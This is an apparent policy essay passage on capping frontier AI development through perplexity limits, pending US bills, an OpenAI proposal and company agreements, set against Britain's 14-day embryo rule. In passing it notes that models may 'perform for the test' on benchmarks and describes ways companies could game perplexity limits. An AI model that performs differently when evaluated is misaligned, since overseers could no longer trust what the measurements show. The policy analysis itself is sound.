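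An employee of the AI evaluation group METR who posts as Tenobrus thinks perplexity is a better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which quotes Tenobrus, notes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 260 on the same passage, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 100. Their average losses are 2.0 and 2.6, which gives perplexities of about 7.4 and 13.5. A tester could correct for the different token counts by averaging the loss over characters instead.

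Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a company that trains a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite too, the worst possible score. Auditors would catch this at once, but they would need to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks. They might also find good-faith changes in method that nobody could clearly classify as gaming.

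Loss also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. On December 4, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but cautioned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the delay to find better training methods.

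There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit at GPT-4's level would therefore have stopped little of what OpenAI achieved in that time.

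Ivanov tried to measure this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models whose developers publish the weights. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose about half as fast as for the best open models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that applied to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly, because if a limit closed off pretraining, companies would put more money into everything else, and the remaining progress might be faster than in his data.

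This would change the form of the research, as an American biologist's switch from new cell lines to approved ones did. People who want safer AI may not welcome the change, since reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems.

Limits could instead apply to what models can do, but the tests used to measure this can also be manipulated. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that benchmarks are a poor basis for oversight because they don't capture how models "perform for the test," and recommends a system based on inquiry. Embryologists never had this problem, because an embryo develops the same way whether or not anyone plans to inspect it.

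The definition in the Sanders-Casar bill would be the hardest to apply. A prosecutor could argue that the best current models already match people across a broad range of tasks, and a developer could answer by listing tasks that most people do better. A law can survive this kind of dispute, as Dickey-Wicker did when scientists and the government spent more than three years in court over the meaning of "research." But the penalty under the Sanders-Casar bill could be prison rather than lost grants, so a cautious company would stay well below where it thought the limit was.

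A waiting period is the proposal most like the 14-day rule, because an inspector could compare the date a company finished a model with the date it first used that model in research. The law would still have to define both events, since a company might call a model unfinished while its engineers were already using it to write code.

### How long the slack would last

Existing compute thresholds let developers train whatever they like, which is probably one reason companies accepted SB 53. The thresholds may well last as reporting rules, but that would be only weak evidence about whether a ceiling on training could last.

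The effect of the OpenAI proposal depends on where the first limit is set, which Altman and Brockman don't specify. If it is well beyond current models, companies could agree to it without giving anything up, as the Warnock Committee's scientists could in 1984. But AI companies would probably reach their limit much sooner than embryologists, who took about 26 years to come close to day 14. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved for almost three years, then improved hugely between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, which came out within about a year of each other. Anyone who had set a limit in 2025 based on the slow years would have overestimated how long it would take to reach.

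An agreement made a year before its limit constrains anyone might still be better than none. Companies accept a rule more easily before they know which of them will reach the limit first, and breaking a public promise has some consequences. But the British debate suggests that people start asking for an extension almost as soon as a limit matters. With AI, that could happen in the same presidential term as the agreement.

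Altman and Brockman intend their limits to move, so a company that wants to go further can try to meet the conditions for the next level and has less reason to attack the whole arrangement. But everyone would prepare for the next level in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues warn of an "overhang" of better training methods that companies have discovered but not used. If the limit loosened, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump. Thieves could also steal the unused methods.

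Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit, because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare, and a later agreement could fix the limit's gaps. They would prefer to restrict research on better training methods too. That would reduce the overhang, but inspectors would have to monitor people's ideas and small experiments as well as large training runs.

The American bills differ most in how soon they would take effect. The Sanders-Casar pause would stop advanced development right away. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. The delay would also give companies time to lobby against rules that had not yet affected anyone.

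### Who could change the rules, and what each side would get

Britain put its most contested number in a statute and let ministers and a regulator adjust much of the rest. None of the proposals for AI has quite this structure. The SAFE draft would let a regulator change its bounds as the technology changes, but it seems to fix none of them in statute. A president who disliked the bounds could appoint someone to relax them, much as Obama reversed Bush's stem cell policy without a vote in Congress.

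The Sanders-Casar bill would put a ban in statute, which is harder to undo. Its pause would be less secure, because it would last only until the new agency has rules and a review process. A president who favored AI development could have the agency write weak rules quickly, while one who opposed it could delay the rules for years, so companies would care more about who ran the agency than about what Congress had written.

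An agreement between companies would be the easiest limit to abandon. American scientists kept to the 14-day limit without a federal law, but for most of that time they lacked the technical means to break it. AI companies could exceed a limit set near today's frontier with their next training run.

The EU's threshold is more flexible than California's. The Commission can change the EU's number without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. In California, a state department will recommend updates each year, but the legislature has to adopt them. The EU can therefore keep up with changes in training more easily, though its number is also easier to revise quietly.

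Lasting compromises also gave people on both sides something they wanted to keep. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, people who fear superintelligence would get a permanent ban on it, and developers could eventually release advanced systems short of superintelligence with federal approval. How much developers would gain depends on how broadly the bill defines superintelligence, and companies whose investors expect them to surpass human ability would probably see the bill as a defeat.

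The SAFE draft would require less of developers but has few benefits for them. It would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and it would leave stronger state laws in force. Some companies have wanted Congress to override those laws since at least 2025, so a later version might include that in exchange for federal limits.

AI limits have the advantage of support from some of the people they would restrict. In the stem cell debate, the scientists whom the rules restricted mostly wanted looser ones. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports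 that several current employees of AI companies also endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. Their support would make it harder for companies to claim that only outsiders want limits, though employees don't control the investors' money.

AI also doesn't yet divide American parties as abortion does, but that could change quickly. Cappelletti thought the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but Democrats take control in January. If Democrats passed a strict law with almost no Republican votes, Republicans might campaign on repealing it. The SAFE draft has only one Republican sponsor.

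### If a rival refuses

The British rule was meant to control what scientists did in Britain, so a foreign laboratory that grew an embryo to day 16 would not have defeated its purpose. Superintelligent AI built in one country could affect people everywhere, so an American ban would lose much of its point if a Chinese company built it, and opponents of the ban would have a strong argument for repeal.

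A market-access rule is less exposed to this problem because it remains effective for everything Europeans buy, even when a developer refuses to comply. The Commission can restrict that developer's sales in Europe, while developers that meet the EU's requirements keep their customers.

An agreement between AI companies would be more fragile. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and they say OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost." But Constantin notes that they don't explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that refused. Even if every company complied, a shared limit would reduce the leaders' advantage, because companies further behind could keep improving until they reached the limit.

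Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to deal with foreign rivals through international agreements and export controls. Lifland and colleagues add that limiting American companies would itself slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers train models partly on the outputs of American models (distillation), and they could also steal American methods. If American models were weaker, they would have less to copy. F in the leakage rate would then be negative, because foreign research would fall along with American research.

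Chinese developers could plausibly benefit from copying American models for a while, but the benefit would shrink as they caught up. Their best models are only months behind, so Chinese developers would probably have little left to copy by the end of an American pause lasting a few years. They would also still be short of chips. But if Chinese models overtook American ones during the pause, Congress might end it before it was clear how much Chinese developers had slowed.

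### A Warnock committee for AI

In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, makes the fullest case for learning from British embryo policy. She argues that the disputes over IVF and embryo research in the 1970s and 1980s anticipated many of those over AI. In her view, Mary Warnock's committee set clear moral limits and found practical ways to enforce them, and the resulting certainty encouraged investment in British life sciences.

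The record partly supports this. British stem cell research did well under licensing, though the country's existing expertise and public funding may explain that just as well as the rules do. The United States also built a large IVF industry under much lighter regulation.

The Conservative peer Baroness Harding (2026) used the same precedent in *AI Systems*, a House of Lords debate on January 8. She acknowledged the fear that technologists "will simply go elsewhere" if Britain legislates, but replied that the country also has to ask what people should build. She offered the Warnock report and the 14-day rule as an example of answering that question well. She wants ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to do something similar for AI, because the government's AI Security Institute studies what models do rather than what they should do.

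Her example doesn't really answer the fear that limits drive research abroad. As she mentioned, scientists in the 1980s could keep embryos alive only briefly, so the 14-day rule gave them no reason to leave. Britain's licenses are better evidence because they restricted experiments that scientists were already doing, and few scientists seem to have left over them. Britain produces few notable AI models, so a British limit on training would restrict little frontier work unless other countries copied it or it applied to foreign models sold in Britain.

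Critics can object that AI moves too fast for this approach. Britain took eight years to get from appointing Warnock's committee in 1982 to passing the law in 1990. Eight years before the Sanders-Casar bill, OpenAI had only just released its first GPT model. Supporters can reply that oversight in Britain began before the law. From 1985 the Medical Research Council and a royal medical college ran a voluntary licensing body, which laboratories generally obeyed. Company commitments such as Anthropic's 14-day wait could fill the same gap. But the council also funded many of the scientists it supervised, which gave them a good reason to cooperate, and OpenAI and Google have no comparable funder.

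The speed of AI progress also matters because much of the disagreement about AI is over how likely a disaster is and whether safeguards would work, and new evidence could change the answers within months. The embryo dispute was mainly about what an embryo is owed, which no experiment was going to settle. A fixed numerical limit is therefore harder to defend for AI, and Altman and Brockman's moving limits have some appeal.

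Private investment is another obstacle, because a binding limit on AI could destroy much of the value that investors hope for. No embryologist had that much to lose from the 14-day limit on embryo research. Investors might prefer strict rules on testing and reporting to years of uncertainty about what the law will allow, but probably not a rule that forbids the product they are paying for. A better reason to think a limit could last is that companies might accept a costly one if it bound their competitors equally, which is roughly what Altman and Brockman have asked for.

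The last objection is that private AI research is hard to see. Britain's regulator inspects private clinics as well as universities, and researchers usually have to get human embryos from fertility patients, who must consent. But an AI researcher can test a new training method without asking anyone outside the company. Large training runs are easier to find, because only a few companies own enough chips, and the SAFE draft's evaluators would see models that customers never do. The evaluators might still miss an idea that an engineer had tested on a small model and was saving until the limit loosened.
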